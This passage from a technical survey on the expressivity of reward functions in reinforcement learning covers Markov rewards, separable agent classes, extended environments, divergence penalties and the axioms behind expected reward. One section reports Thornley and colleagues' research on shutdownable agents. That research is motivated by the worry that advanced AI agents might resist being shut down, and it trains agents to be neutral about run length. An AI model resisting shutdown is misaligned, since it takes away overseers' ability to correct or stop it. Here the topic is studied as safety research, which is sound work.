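Checking the fringe is enough because, by the same fact about policy improvement, a series of single-state changes leads from any bad policy to an optimal one without ever lowering V. If the constraints hold, every optimal policy is good, so the series must pass through the fringe before it enters the good set. The bad policy's V is therefore no higher than some fringe policy's V, which the constraints require to be lower than every good policy's V.

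Checking only the fringe policies saves a lot of work. With four states and three actions, there are 81 deterministic policies, and each differs from 8 others in exactly one state. If two policies are good, the procedure checks at most 16 fringe policies instead of all 79 bad ones. Abel and colleagues bound the size of the fringe by the number of actions times the number of good policies, which leaves out the number of states. In this example, their bound allows at most 3 fringe policies for a single good policy, but there are 8. The corrected bound is still polynomial, so their conclusion that the procedure runs in polynomial time still holds.

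The linear programming procedure requires rewards that can take any real value. Abel and colleagues prove that if every reward must be 0 or 1 and depends only on the next state, deciding whether some reward produces a given list of comparisons between policies is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. This hardness result depends on deterministic rewards. If the environment can give a reward of 1 with any chosen probability, the expected reward can be any number between 0 and 1, and linear programming works again.

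A designer who doesn't know which of several processes the agent will face can combine the constraints for all of them in one program. The program may have no solution, even if each process has a suitable reward of its own. In Abel and colleagues' example, the start state leads at random to $s_1$ or $s_2$, and the good policies take $a_1$ in $s_1$ and $a_2$ in $s_2$. In one process, $a_1$ keeps the agent where it is and $a_2$ moves it to the other state. In the second, the effects are reversed. Good policies therefore end up in $s_1$ in the first process and in $s_2$ in the second, so no reward that depends only on the state can favour them in both. A reward that also depends on the action can, by rewarding $a_1$ in $s_1$ and $a_2$ in $s_2$. Abel and colleagues suspected, but did not prove, that similar failures exist for such rewards too.

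### How often a reward exists

Abel and colleagues ran the procedure on random sets of policies in small processes to see how common the failures are. The standard process had four states, three actions, γ = 0.95 and randomly chosen transition probabilities. They varied six features one at a time: the number of states, the number of actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the number of good policies, and how much those policies differed. For each setting, they drew 200 sets and tested both versions.

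In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. Clearly more sets had one in the range version than in the equal-value version. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the number of good policies grew and as those policies became more different from one another. The authors warn that these trends may be specific to the processes they chose.

A second experiment tested whether an agent could learn from a reward designed this way. It used a well-known four-by-three grid world with a goal, a fire and a wall. Each move had a 0.35 probability of slipping, which took the agent at right angles to the intended direction. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, they chose a safe direction and relied on slips to make progress.

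The learner used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. It trained for 250 episodes of 10 steps in each of 50 runs. With the designed reward, its policy quickly matched one of the two acceptable policies. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, its policy ended slightly further from an acceptable policy on average. The usual reward encourages a different, less cautious way of reaching the goal, so this result doesn't show that it is worse. The designed reward also had the advantage of containing detailed knowledge of the acceptable policies.

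### One threshold or several

The procedure decides individual cases. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives geometric conditions for any finite sets of good and bad policies, which may include policies that act at random. These conditions use the convex hull of a set of points, which is the set of all weighted averages of those points.

A single Markov reward and threshold *c* can give every good policy V ≥ *c* and every bad policy V < *c* if and only if the convex hulls of the good and bad occupancy vectors do not intersect. If the hulls share a point, some weighted average of good policies' values equals some weighted average of bad policies' values, which is impossible when the first must be at least *c* and the second below it. If the hulls are disjoint, a hyperplane strictly separates them, because the hulls of finite sets are closed and bounded,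 and this hyperplane gives the reward and threshold. In the two-state example, the good vectors and the bad vectors have the same midpoint, so no such reward exists.

Miura also allows several Markov rewards, each with its own threshold, and accepts a policy only if it meets all the thresholds. Suitable rewards and thresholds exist if and only if no bad vector lies in the convex hull of the good ones. The condition is necessary because the points that meet every threshold form a convex set, so if all the good vectors meet the thresholds, every point in their hull does too. It is sufficient because a hyperplane can separate each bad vector from the hull. Each hyperplane gives one reward and threshold, so there never need to be more rewards than bad policies, and sometimes fewer are enough. For example, if only $\pi_{22}$ is good, a single reward for playing $a_2$ excludes the other three policies.

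The condition holds for deterministic policies whenever no good policy has the same occupancy vector as a bad one. The occupancy vector of a deterministic policy is a corner of the polytope of all occupancy vectors, so it isn't an average of other vectors in the polytope.

Miura's solution to the two-state example uses two rewards. Playing $a_1$ earns 0 of each, and playing $a_2$ earns 1 of the first and −1 of the second. With γ = 0.9, the thresholds are 2 and −8. If both actions move the agent to the other state, the totals are as follows.

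| Policy | First total (at least 2) | Second total (at least −8) | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{11}$ | 0 | 0 | no |
| $\pi_{12}$ | 4.74 | −4.74 | yes |
| $\pi_{21}$ | 5.26 | −5.26 | yes |
| $\pi_{22}$ | 10 | −10 | no |

The thresholds therefore accept exactly the two good policies. In effect, they require a discounted count of $a_2$ between 2 and 8. A policy's count depends on the transitions. If $a_1$ kept the agent in the same state, $\pi_{12}$ would never leave $s_0$ or play $a_2$, so it would fail the first threshold.

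The thresholds apply to averages, so some agents that never show the pattern also meet them. An agent that starts each run by choosing one of the two bad policies with equal probability has totals of 5 and −5, which meet both thresholds, even though it repeats a single action forever in every run. The reward for switching actions gives this agent nothing because it never switches.

### Which sets of policies can be exactly the optimal ones

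Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give a condition for a Markov reward to make exactly the policies in a given set optimal, where policies may act at random. They state that such a reward exists if and only if there is some choice of one or more allowed actions for each state such that the set contains exactly the policies that use only allowed actions.

If such a list exists, a reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for all others makes these policies optimal. Conversely, every reward determines the highest total obtainable after each action in each state, and the allowed actions in a state are those with the greatest total.

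In the two-state example, $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$ together use both actions in both states, so any list that allows them also allows the bad policies. For the same reason, no Markov reward can express the grid-world task of always moving in the same direction. The proposition also implies that no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy. All three actions would have to be allowed, and then "always rock" would be optimal too.

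The proposition needs a correction for states that a policy never visits. Skalse and Abate call a policy optimal if it has the highest value $V$ from the start, but under this definition both directions of the proposition can fail. Suppose that action $a_2$ keeps the agent in the start state $s_0$, while $a_1$ moves it from $s_0$ to $s_1$, where it stays forever.

First, suppose the list allows only $a_2$ in $s_0$ and only $a_1$ in $s_1$. The only policy that fits is $\pi_{21}$. Neither $\pi_{21}$ nor $\pi_{22}$ ever reaches $s_1$, so they have the same V under every reward, and $\pi_{22}$ is optimal whenever $\pi_{21}$ is. No reward can therefore make $\pi_{21}$ the only optimal policy, even though a list can single it out. Abel and colleagues use a similar set as another example of what no Markov reward can express.

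For the other direction, let $a_2$ in $s_1$ earn −1 and every other state-action pair earn 0. Then $\pi_{11}$, $\pi_{21}$ and $\pi_{22}$ are optimal with V = 0, and $\pi_{12}$ has a negative V. No list of allowed actions describes exactly these optimal policies. It would have to allow $a_1$ in $s_0$ to include $\pi_{11}$ and $a_2$ in $s_1$ to include $\pi_{22}$, so it would also admit $\pi_{12}$.

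We can repair the proposition either by calling a policy optimal only if it has the highest value from every state, or by keeping the original definition and applying the list only to the states that the policy in question can reach. If every policy can reach every state, no repair is needed.

The proposition helps explain the results of Abel and colleagues' first experiment. In an environment with four states and three actions, where every policy can reach every state, each state has seven possible lists of allowed actions. In the equal-value version, therefore, only 7⁴ = 2,401 sets of deterministic policies have a suitable reward, out of about 2.4 × 10²⁴ non-empty sets. These include all 81 sets with a single policy. A pair of policies has a suitable reward only if the two differ in exactly one state, as 324 of the 3,240 pairs (10%) do. Among sets of three policies, 108 of 85,320 (about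 0.13%) have a suitable reward. No set of five does, because the size of the set must be a product of whole numbers no greater than 3.

Miura's condition for a single reward concerns thresholds, although Skalse and Abate describe it as a condition for optimality. For example, the set containing $\pi_{11}$, $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$ in the original two-state example satisfies Miura's condition, but no reward can make exactly these three of the four deterministic policies optimal.

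### Comparison with the theorem for history-based agents

Miura's condition for one threshold rests on the same geometry as the theorem for history-based agents. It requires that two convex hulls, one for the good policies and one for the bad, don't meet, whereas the theorem requires a set and its complement to both be closed under mixtures. But Miura classifies only finitely many policies as good or bad and leaves the rest unclassified, including most lotteries over the good and bad ones. This is why there can be a margin between the good and bad totals, which would be impossible if every mixture had to count as good or bad.

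If the designer must classify every stochastic policy, the margin disappears and disjoint hulls are no longer enough. In a process with one state and three actions, a policy's occupancy vector is its action probabilities multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), so the tie-break set corresponds to a set of policies. Whether a policy belongs to it depends on the probability of *a*, and on the probability of *b* only if the probability of *a* is exactly 1/2. The set and its complement are both convex, but no Markov reward with a threshold separates them.

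The finite model is simpler than the general one when the good policies must be exactly the optimal ones. Optimal sets correspond to exposed faces, the sets of points where some linear function reaches its maximum, and every face of a polytope is exposed. So if policies with the same occupancy vector are either all good or all bad, some Markov reward makes exactly the good policies optimal whenever their vectors form a non-empty face. Each face consists of the vectors in which certain entries are zero, which means that the policies never take certain actions in certain states. A face therefore corresponds to a list of allowed actions, as before, except that the list doesn't restrict what a policy does in states it never visits.

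Optimal history-based agents can also exchange parts of their behaviour and stay optimal, but only after histories that both can reach. In the two-state example, $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$ differ in their first action, so they share no history after it. A reward that depends on history can therefore make both optimal without making $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{22}$ optimal. Under a Markov reward, the best actions in a state don't depend on what a policy did earlier. Both policies keep returning to the same two states, so an action that is optimal for one in either state is also optimal for the other.

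## Changing the assumptions to reach more classes

No environment of the kind considered so far separates the agents whose probability of opening with *a* is from 0.4 to 0.6 from all other agents. The earlier proof mixes two non-members, "always *a*" and "always *b*", to produce a member. It assumes that the environment responds only to what an agent does, that the population of agents includes the mixture, and that the score is an expected total. Dropping any one of these assumptions lets a designer reach the class, though each change has a drawback. Allowing rewards that are not real numbers helps with the tie-break set but not with this class.

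### Letting the environment inspect the agent

An ordinary environment receives only the history. In their work on self-reflection, Alexander and colleagues introduced extended environments, which also receive the agent itself. An extended environment can simulate the agent and base rewards on what it would do in situations that never arise. They compare this to an obstacle course with no button, where spikes appear if the runner would have stepped on a button had there been one.

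In an extended environment, equivalent agents can get different total rewards. For example, the earlier pair of agents both always play *a* in practice but respond differently to a history that neither can reach. Before the interaction starts, an extended environment can show that history to a simulation of the agent and give an initial reward of 1 if the simulation responds with *a*, and 0 otherwise. If all later rewards are 0, the two agents have totals of 1 and 0.

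The formal definitions cover deterministic agents, but the idea also works for stochastic ones. To reward the agents with P(*a*) from 0.4 to 0.6, the environment sends a fixed first percept, looks up the agent's probability of responding with *a*, and gives a reward of 1 if that probability is in the range. "Always *a*" and "always *b*" get 0, and their equal mixture gets 1. The averaging result doesn't apply here because its proof multiplies every agent's action probabilities by the same percept probabilities, while in this environment the percept that follows a given history depends on which agent is acting.

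The same method separates any class with a margin of 1 if the environment checks whether the agent belongs to it. The question of what an environment can reward is therefore trivial unless something limits the environment's inspection of the agent.

One limit is computation. Alexander and colleagues call an extended environment computable if a program can work out its percepts from the history and any program for the agent, with the same result whichever of the agent's programs it receives. If those programs give probabilities only to a chosen accuracy, no method can always tell whether P(*a*) is exactly 0.4 or very slightly less. A gradual reward avoids this difficulty. Let *d* be the distance from P(*a*) to the nearest number in the range, and let the environment give a reward of 1 with probability 1 − *d*. All members then have V = 1, an agent with P(*a*) = 0.61 has V = 0.99, and "always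 *a*" has V = 0.6. This makes the class separable again, but without a margin, because agents just outside the range can have V as close to 1 as we like.

The designer may not need to see the probabilities at all. Suppose that *a* and *b* are the only actions and that the environment can run one fresh copy of the agent, with its own independent randomness. It shows both the same first percept and gives a reward of 1 if they choose different actions. An agent that plays *a* with probability *p* has

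$$V = 2p(1-p).$$

This is 0.5 for a fair coin, 0.48 at *p* = 0.4 and *p* = 0.6, and 0 for an agent that always plays *a* or always plays *b*. The agents with V of at least 0.48 are exactly the target class.

An ordinary environment can't get this result by rewinding and having the agent choose again. Alexander and colleagues point out that the agent would remember the first attempt, and that this memory might change its choice.

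Their software library does use copies. The designer gives the environment the code that creates agents. The environment uses this code to make untrained copies, which it can train on any imagined history. The copies show what the agent itself would do only if two copies with the same training act identically within a run, for example by reading from the same list of random numbers. The comparison above would then fail, because the copy would always match the agent. To reward randomness, a designer needs copies with the same probabilities as the agent but different random draws.

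Extended environments can also reach a class that ordinary ones cannot, the agents that ignore rewards. One environment in the library gives a reward of 1 if the agent's action is what it would have been had all past rewards been 0, and −1 otherwise. This doesn't separate the class, because an agent that reacts only to negative rewards never receives one here and so scores as well as an agent that ignores all rewards. A modified version works for deterministic agents. It draws a random finite sequence of percepts, shows it to one copy of the agent, shows a second copy the same sequence with all rewards set to 0, and gives a reward of 1 if both copies act alike throughout. If every finite sequence has a positive probability, only agents that ignore rewards have V = 1.

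A learning agent may still fail to find out what such an environment rewards. Alexander and colleagues tested four standard learning algorithms in an environment that shows a button on a quarter of the turns. Pushing it earns 1 and not pushing it earns −1. On the other turns, the agent's action makes no difference, and it gets −1 if it would have pushed a button and 1 if it wouldn't have. Always pushing earns −0.5 per turn on average, and never pushing earns 0.5. After 100,000 steps, the algorithms' averages ranged from −0.50 to −0.24. The agents could see that pushing the button earned a reward, but nothing they observed connected pushing to the losses on other turns.

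### Agents that cannot remember

A designer who doesn't have a copy of the agent can put the same agent in the same situation twice, as long as it can't remember the first time. This changes the assumption that every mixture counts as an agent.

Suppose an agent chooses between a short and a long run in each of two rounds. The first choice earns 1. The second earns 1 if it differs from the first and 0.9 if it repeats it. An agent without memory chooses the short run with the same probability *p* both times, so it repeats itself with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², and

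$$V = 2-0.1\,\bigl(p^2+(1-p)^2\bigr)=1.9+0.2\,p(1-p).$$

V is 1.95 at *p* = 1/2 and 1.90 at *p* = 0 or 1, so the fair coin is the only optimum. The part of V that varies with *p* is a tenth of the score in the copy example, because a second round without memory has the same effect as a copy.

An agent that remembers its first choice and switches gets 2, more than the coin-tosser. The averaging theorem still holds for agents with memory. The coin-tosser is equivalent to an equal mixture of the four fixed plans (short-short, short-long, long-short and long-long), so its total is the average of 1.9, 2, 2 and 1.9. It can be uniquely best in the restricted class only because the two switching plans need memory and are therefore excluded. A lottery between "always short" and "always long" is also excluded, because it needs memory to repeat the result of the draw.

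The designer can also choose a different optimum. If every short run earns an extra 0.04, the total becomes 1.9 + 0.28*p* − 0.2*p*², which is highest at *p* = 0.7.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) developed a reward of this kind in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. They worry that advanced artificial agents might resist being shut down, so they want agents that are neutral about how long they run. They say an agent prefers one option to another if it is certain to choose the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. They want an agent that has preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths, so it should choose the length at random and make the best of whichever length it chooses.

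Their agents play many short games in a row, called mini-episodes, which together form a meta-episode. In mini-episode number *i*, collecting a coin of value *c* earns

$$\lambda^{\,N-(i-1)/k}\;\frac{c}{m}.$$

Here *N* is the number of earlier mini-episodes in which the agent chose the current length, *k* is the number of available lengths, and *m* is the most that an agent could collect in a run of that length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1, so each repetition of a length lowers the reward for it. The two-round example leaves out the term (*i* − 1)/*k*. Including it changes the totals for *p* = 1, *p* = 1/2 and switching to about 1.95, 2.00 and 2.05, but their ranking stays the same.

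Thornley and colleagues prove that if a meta-episode has at least two mini-episodes, every policy that maximizes the meta-episode's expected total reward chooses all lengths with equal probability and collects as much as possible for each length. The proof depends on the agent being unable to tell the mini-episodes apart, which forces it to use the same probabilities in each.

They tested the reward in small grid worlds. In the main one, a mini-episode lasted four steps, or eight if the agent stepped on a button that delayed shutdown. The agent could observe its position, the remaining coins and whether the button was still there, but not which mini-episode it was in. Ten agents trained with the new reward and ten with an ordinary reward for coins, each for 2,048 meta-episodes of 64 mini-episodes, with λ = 0.9. All of them learned with a simple version of REINFORCE, which adjusts action probabilities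 directly. Methods that learn the value of each action and then pick the highest can't learn to choose at random.

| Reward | Neutrality (maximum 1) | Usefulness (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| Lower for repeated lengths | 0.995 | 0.900 |

Neutrality is the entropy, in bits, of the agent's choice of length. Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given that choice. Agents with the ordinary reward almost always pressed the button, while agents with the new reward pressed it about half the time. Both kinds of agent then collected the most valuable coin they could reach. The new reward made the choice of length nearly random, with only a small reduction in the coins collected.

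A further test no longer adjusted for how much each length could earn. One length had a coin worth 1, and the other had a coin worth between 0.01 and 100. Neutrality, measured as entropy, stayed above 0.5 when the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. This result is weaker than it may seem, because an agent that chooses one length 89% of the time also has an entropy of about 0.5.

The drawback of this approach is that it restricts the agent's memory. An agent with a clock or a log of earlier runs could earn the highest total without any randomness by alternating between short and long runs. The experiments also don't test the step from neutrality to accepting shutdown. Thornley and colleagues argue for it separately, on the assumption that a competent agent won't sacrifice anything to shift probability between options if it has no preference between them.

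### Counting only deterministic agents

A designer who is sure that every agent is deterministic can also ignore mixtures. Without mixtures, a margin is possible again, as in the earlier example with rewards of 1 and −1, and some new classes become separable. One such class consists of the agents that eventually play only *a* as long as every percept is blank.

The environment sends blank percepts with reward 0. After each *b*, it gives a reward of −1 with probability 1/2, and once it has done so it gives no more rewards. If an agent would play *b* a total of *N* times while seeing only blanks, then

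$$V = 2^{-N}-1.$$

V is above −1 if *N* is finite and equals −1 if *N* is infinite, so the environment separates the deterministic agents that settle on *a* from those that don't. The threshold fails for random agents. For example, the equal mixture of "always *a*" and "always *b*" has V = −1/2, which is above −1 as it is for members of the class, even though the mixture isn't certain to settle on *a*.

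Whether to count random agents therefore matters, and Alexander and Pedersen tried to state this precisely. They define a translation between two frameworks as something that turns each agent of the first into an agent of the second and each environment of the second into an environment of the first. It must preserve which of two agents scores higher in every environment. They compare four frameworks, which differ in whether agents and environments can be random, so there are twelve possible translations. With whole-number rewards, they conclude that five of these exist and seven don't.

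Four of the seven negative results concern translations from random agents to deterministic ones, and they follow from the earlier argument about rising whole-number totals.

The other three are wrong under the paper's own definition. Their proof compares the totals of one agent in different environments, but a translation only has to preserve comparisons between agents in the same environment. One very crude translation that does this turns every deterministic agent that opens with *a* after some fixed percept into "always *a*", and every other deterministic agent into "always *b*". It turns each environment into one that sends that percept and gives at most one reward, of 1. Agents that open with *a* get the reward if "always *a*" scored higher in the original environment, and all other agents get it if "always *b*" did. If the two tied, no agent gets it.

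This construction translates deterministic agents and environments into frameworks where either or both may be random. A similar construction, which mixes "always *a*" and "always *b*", handles the remaining case. So eight translations exist, and the four missing ones all go from random agents to deterministic ones. A stricter definition that preserved more differences between agents might make the original claim about environments true.

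### Penalizing divergence from a reference agent

The designer can keep ordinary environments and all random agents but change what the agents maximize. One option is to subtract a penalty that grows as an agent's action probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference agent.

Consider a single choice. Let *q* be the reference probabilities, *p* the agent's, *r*(*y*) the reward for action *y*, and β > 0 the weight of the penalty. The score is

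$$F(p)=\sum_y p(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of *p* from *q*. It is zero if the two are equal and positive otherwise. To find the best *p*, define

$$p^*(y)=\frac{q(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y q(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Solving for the reward gives *r*(*y*) = β ln(*p*\*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)) + β ln *Z*. Substituting this into the score gives

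$$F(p)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{p^*(y)}.$$

The first term doesn't depend on *p*, and the sum is the divergence of *p* from *p*\*. The only optimum is therefore *p* = *p*\*.

The designer can also choose a target *t* that gives positive probability to the same actions as the reference, then compute rewards that produce it. Setting *r*(*y*) = β ln(*t*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)) makes *Z* equal 1 and *p*\* equal *t*. Suppose the reference plays *a* and *b* with probability 0.5 each, the target plays *a* with probability 0.7, and β = 1. The rewards are then ln 1.4 ≈ 0.336 for *a* and ln 0.6 ≈ −0.511 for *b*, a gap of about 0.85.

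| Agent | Expected reward | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* with probability 0.7 | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0 |
| Fair coin | −0.087 | 0 | −0.087 |
| Always *a* | 0.336 | 0.693 | −0.357 |
| Always *b* | −0.511 | 0.693 | −1.204 |

"Always *a*" would be best if only expected reward counted, but the penalty makes the random target the unique optimum. No environment can make it the unique optimum for an agent that maximizes V.

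The method extends to longer interactions. Suppose the environment rewards action *y* after history *h* with β ln(*t*(*y*|*h*)/*q*(*y*|*h*)), where *t* is the target, and the penalty applies at every step. Then reward minus penalty for an agent π is β ln(*t*(*y*|*h*)/π(*y*|*h*)), which, averaged over the agent's choice of action, is −β times the agent's divergence from the target. Over any fixed number of steps, the target scores 0, and every agent that departs from it after a history that can occur scores less on average.

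The target has to play the same set of actions as the reference. The penalty for playing an action that the reference never plays is infinite. If the reference plays an action that the target never does, the reward for that action would have to be minus infinity, and finite rewards can only bring the optimum close to the target.

When *a* and *b* have equal rewards and the reference is a fair coin, the agents with P(*a*) from 0.4 to 0.6 are those that score at least about −0.02. An equal mixture of two agents can score higher than both because its penalty is smaller than the average of theirs. For instance, "always *a*" and "always *b*" each have a penalty of 0.693, but their equal mixture has a penalty of 0.

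The penalty for an action depends on how likely the agent was to take it, which the history doesn't record. The designer therefore has to read the agent's probabilities, as some extended environments do. This is easy if the agent's program calculates them before drawing an action. The designer also needs the target's probabilities to set the rewards, just as the environment for a single deterministic agent had to contain a copy of that agent. Thornley and colleagues list a penalty of this kind among the methods they plan to compare with their own.

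### Several totals and attitudes to risk

A score can also combine several expected totals. Suppose *a* earns one point of one kind, *b* earns one point of another, and the score is the smaller of the two expected totals. An agent that opens with *a* with probability *p* then scores min(*p*, 1 − *p*). Only the fair coin (*p* = 0.5) gets the highest score, and the agents that score at least 0.4 are again those with *p* from 0.4 to 0.6.

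Skalse and Abate asked when a single Markov reward can rank all policies in a finite decision process in the same order as a combination of this kind. They proved that if any Markov reward can, then some weighted sum of the original rewards can too. The geometry of occupancy vectors makes this plausible. If the order depends only on the original totals, the new total can't differ between policies whose original totals are all equal. Since the new total is also linear in the occupancy vector, it is a weighted sum of the original totals, plus a constant.

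They apply the theorem to four ways of combining rewards:

- Ranking policies by their lowest total fails unless one reward always gives the lowest total.
- Ranking by one total and using another to break ties fails if the two rewards really differ, meaning that neither is constant and they don't produce the same order or opposite orders.
- Counting how many totals reach their thresholds fails if any threshold separates some policies from others.
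- Maximizing one total once another has reached a threshold fails unless every policy meets the threshold, none exceeds it, or both rewards produce the same order.

These results are about whole orderings of policies, so they don't show that a class is out of reach. For example, an ordering might rank policies only by whether their total under a single reward reaches a threshold. No Markov reward reproduces that ordering, because the ordering has only two levels while V takes every value in between. But the original reward still separates the policies that reach the threshold from those that don't.

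Such combinations need their own learning methods, but Skalse and Abate don't regard this as a serious obstacle. Algorithms already exist for some of them, and if the score is a smooth function of the totals, a learner can follow its gradient.

Their second theorem concerns risk. Someone might prefer a guaranteed total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, which averages 5.5. Economists often model such preferences by averaging a concave function of the total, one that rises more and more slowly, instead of the total itself. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all possible sequences of states and actions in the same order, then one's total is a positive multiple of the other's, plus a constant. The total of a new Markov reward therefore can't be the logarithm, or any other curved function, of the original total. They don't know whether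 the condition on the discount factor is necessary.

This theorem limits only Markov rewards, not expected reward in general. In a task of fixed length, an environment can give a reward only at the end, with a probability proportional to the desired function of the total. V is then the average of that function. But V still averages over mixtures, so this type of risk aversion doesn't help with any class that fails a closure. The same applies to the goal of keeping a total within a given range in each run, if the score is the probability of success. Abel and Ho mention work by Ávila Pires and colleagues on goals of this form.

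### The axioms behind expected reward

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out which conditions a goal must meet for a reward to express it. They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories. They start from four axioms from von Neumann and Morgenstern: completeness, transitivity, independence (mixing both options with the same third one doesn't change which is better) and continuity. The first three are the conditions in Hausner's theorem.

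A preference satisfies all four if and only if one can assign each history a number, its utility, so that better distributions have higher average utility. One can then define the reward for each step as the change in utility when that step is added to the history. In general, this reward depends on the whole history.

For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Putting the same step *s* before two distributions must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(*s*) that depends only on that step. If the factor is always 1, somebody who faces two equally likely histories doesn't mind which of them an extra step delays. The five axioms hold if and only if there is a Markov reward *r*, with a discount that may vary from step to step, such that the utility *u* satisfies

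$$u(s\cdot h)=r(s)+\gamma(s)\,u(h),$$

where *s*·*h* is the history *h* with the step *s* in front.

Scores that favour P(*a*) near 1/2 violate independence. Suppose *a* and *b* are equally good. Independence requires that they stay equally good when each is mixed half and half with *b*, so an even lottery between *a* and *b* should be as good as getting *b* for certain. The lowest-total score and the divergence penalty both rank the lottery higher.

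Averaging a concave function of the total satisfies all four original axioms, since that function serves as the utility. What it usually violates is the fifth. There is an exception if the discount may vary. Let *R* be an undiscounted total of rewards that are never negative, and let the utility be 1 − $e^{-\alpha R}$ for some α > 0. Putting a step with reward *x* in front of a history with utility *u* gives

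$$1-e^{-\alpha x}(1-u)=(1-e^{-\alpha x})+e^{-\alpha x}u.$$

This has the required form, with a new reward of 1 − $e^{-\alpha x}$ and a discount of $e^{-\alpha x}$. A designer who can set the discount at each step can therefore express this form of risk aversion with a Markov reward. Skalse and Abate rule it out because they keep the discount fixed.

Completeness excludes goals with values that can't be compared. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore warns that accepting the reward hypothesis, the claim that maximizing expected total reward captures everything we mean by goals, means leaving such goals out.

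Thornley and colleagues argue that their agents have incomplete preferences in this sense. The agents choose a long run with a coin worth 2 over a long run with a coin worth 1, but they choose at random between either of these and a short run with a coin worth 1. If choosing at random meant the options were equally good, the two long runs would be equally good too. The evidence comes from separate agents trained in different grid worlds. Thornley and colleagues expect that a single agent would behave this way in all of them, but they haven't yet shown it.

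Their training signal is still an ordinary number, and it ranks all outcomes of a whole meta-episode completely. The incompleteness appears only in the agent's choices within a single mini-episode. So a reward that satisfies the axioms over a long interaction can produce behaviour that violates them within parts of that interaction, provided the agent can't remember one part during the next.

### Rewards that are not real numbers

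The tie-break set, whose members rank above the pair P(*a*) = 1/2, P(*b*) = 1/4 in lexicographic order, calls for a different change. Two rewards compared lexicographically separate it, as described earlier. The designer can also combine these into one reward by using a number system that contains an infinitesimal ε, which is greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number. If *a* earns 1 and *b* earns ε, then

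$$V = P(a)+P(b)\,\varepsilon,$$

and the members are the agents with V above 1/2 + ε/4. Unlike a real bonus for *b*, an infinitesimal one never outweighs a difference in P(*a*).

In this system, a mixture's V is still the weighted average of its parts' V. The half of the theorem's proof that derives the closures from separability uses only this fact, so both closures remain necessary. No infinitesimal reward can therefore separate the agents whose P(*a*) is between 0.4 and 0.6 from the other agents.

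If the designer can use a list with as many rewards as needed, the closures also become sufficient for classes that depend on behaviour after finitely many histories. This follows from the lexicographic description of hemispaces, because an environment with rewards of −1, 0 and 1 can produce each linear function in that description, up to a positive factor and a constant.

Alexander's *The Archimedean trap* gives a separate argument, about general intelligence, for going beyond the real numbers. Alexander and Pedersen list infinite and infinitesimal rewards among the variations that would need a more general theory of frameworks than theirs. They also note that *Reward is enough* doesn't specify which numbers its rewards may be, so its conjecture doesn't rule out such rewards.

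These rewards depend on exact ties, which is a weakness in practice. A learner that estimates P(*a*) from a finite number of runs can't distinguish 1/2 from 0.5001, and its estimates for two agents will rarely be equal, so the reward for *b* would hardly ever count. If the designer treated nearly equal estimates as ties, some members would rank below some non-members, just as they do with a small real bonus.

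## What the theorems imply for trained agents

The theorems of Alexander and colleagues compare the expected total rewards of agents that already exist, and their paper defines no training process. A designer who wants to train an agent has to keep three claims apart:

- The environment ranks every member of the target class above every other agent.
- Some member of the class is optimal in the environment.
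- A given training method, run in the environment, ends with a member of the class.

If an environment ranks all members of a set above all non-members, any optimal agent must be a member. But a member can be optimal even when the environment doesn't rank the set this way. For example, no environment ranks all deterministic agents above all others. Yet in any environment that gives no rewards after some fixed round, some deterministic agent is optimal, because every agent has the same V as some lottery over deterministic agents.

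### From "not separable" to "not trainable"

It is tempting to conclude that if a class is not separable, training cannot reliably produce its members. The argument would go like this:

1. No environment ranks the members above all other agents.
2. The outcome of training depends only on how the environment ranks agents by total reward.
3. If so, training reliably produces members only when the members rank above all other agents.
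4. Therefore, training cannot reliably produce members.

The separability theorem can establish the first step, but the other premises are false.

Training only has to produce one member of the class, so the environment's ranking of the other members doesn't matter. For example, no environment separates the computable agents from all others, but every agent trained on a computer is computable.

Agents that ignore rewards are a less trivial example of a class that no environment separates. But in much of deep reinforcement learning, a training program uses the rewards to adjust a neural network that receives only observations. Once training stops, the network cannot respond to rewards, because they are not among its inputs. (The network and its training program together form a different agent, which does respond to rewards.) The designer can therefore guarantee that the trained network ignores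 rewards by leaving them out of its inputs, although no choice of rewards could guarantee this.

The outcome also depends on which agents the network can represent. The proofs that a class is not separable often use a mixture, and a network without memory may be unable to act as that mixture. The class can then be separable among the agents the network can represent, as with the agents that choose the length of their run at random.

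A trained agent's behavior also depends on where its training started. Developers of language models first train a network to predict text and only later use rewards. Suppose that such a model takes *a* as its first action about half the time, and that the later rewards don't depend on that action. The rewards then don't push P(*a*) up or down, so the finished agent may well have P(*a*) between 0.4 and 0.6, even though no environment separates the class of agents in that range.

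The theorem rules out a perfect pass mark for any class of agents that is not separable. Suppose a designer accepts an agent if and only if its V in a test environment reaches some threshold. Whatever the environment and threshold, the accepted agents form a separable set, so they cannot be exactly the members of such a class. To check that an agent ignores rewards, the designer has to look at its inputs or its code.

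Even for a separable class, a pass mark has limited precision. If totals lie between 0 and 1, the average of 10,000 test runs has a standard error of up to 0.005. Since no environment can guarantee a margin, some non-members always score within that distance of a member.

### Separable classes that training never reaches

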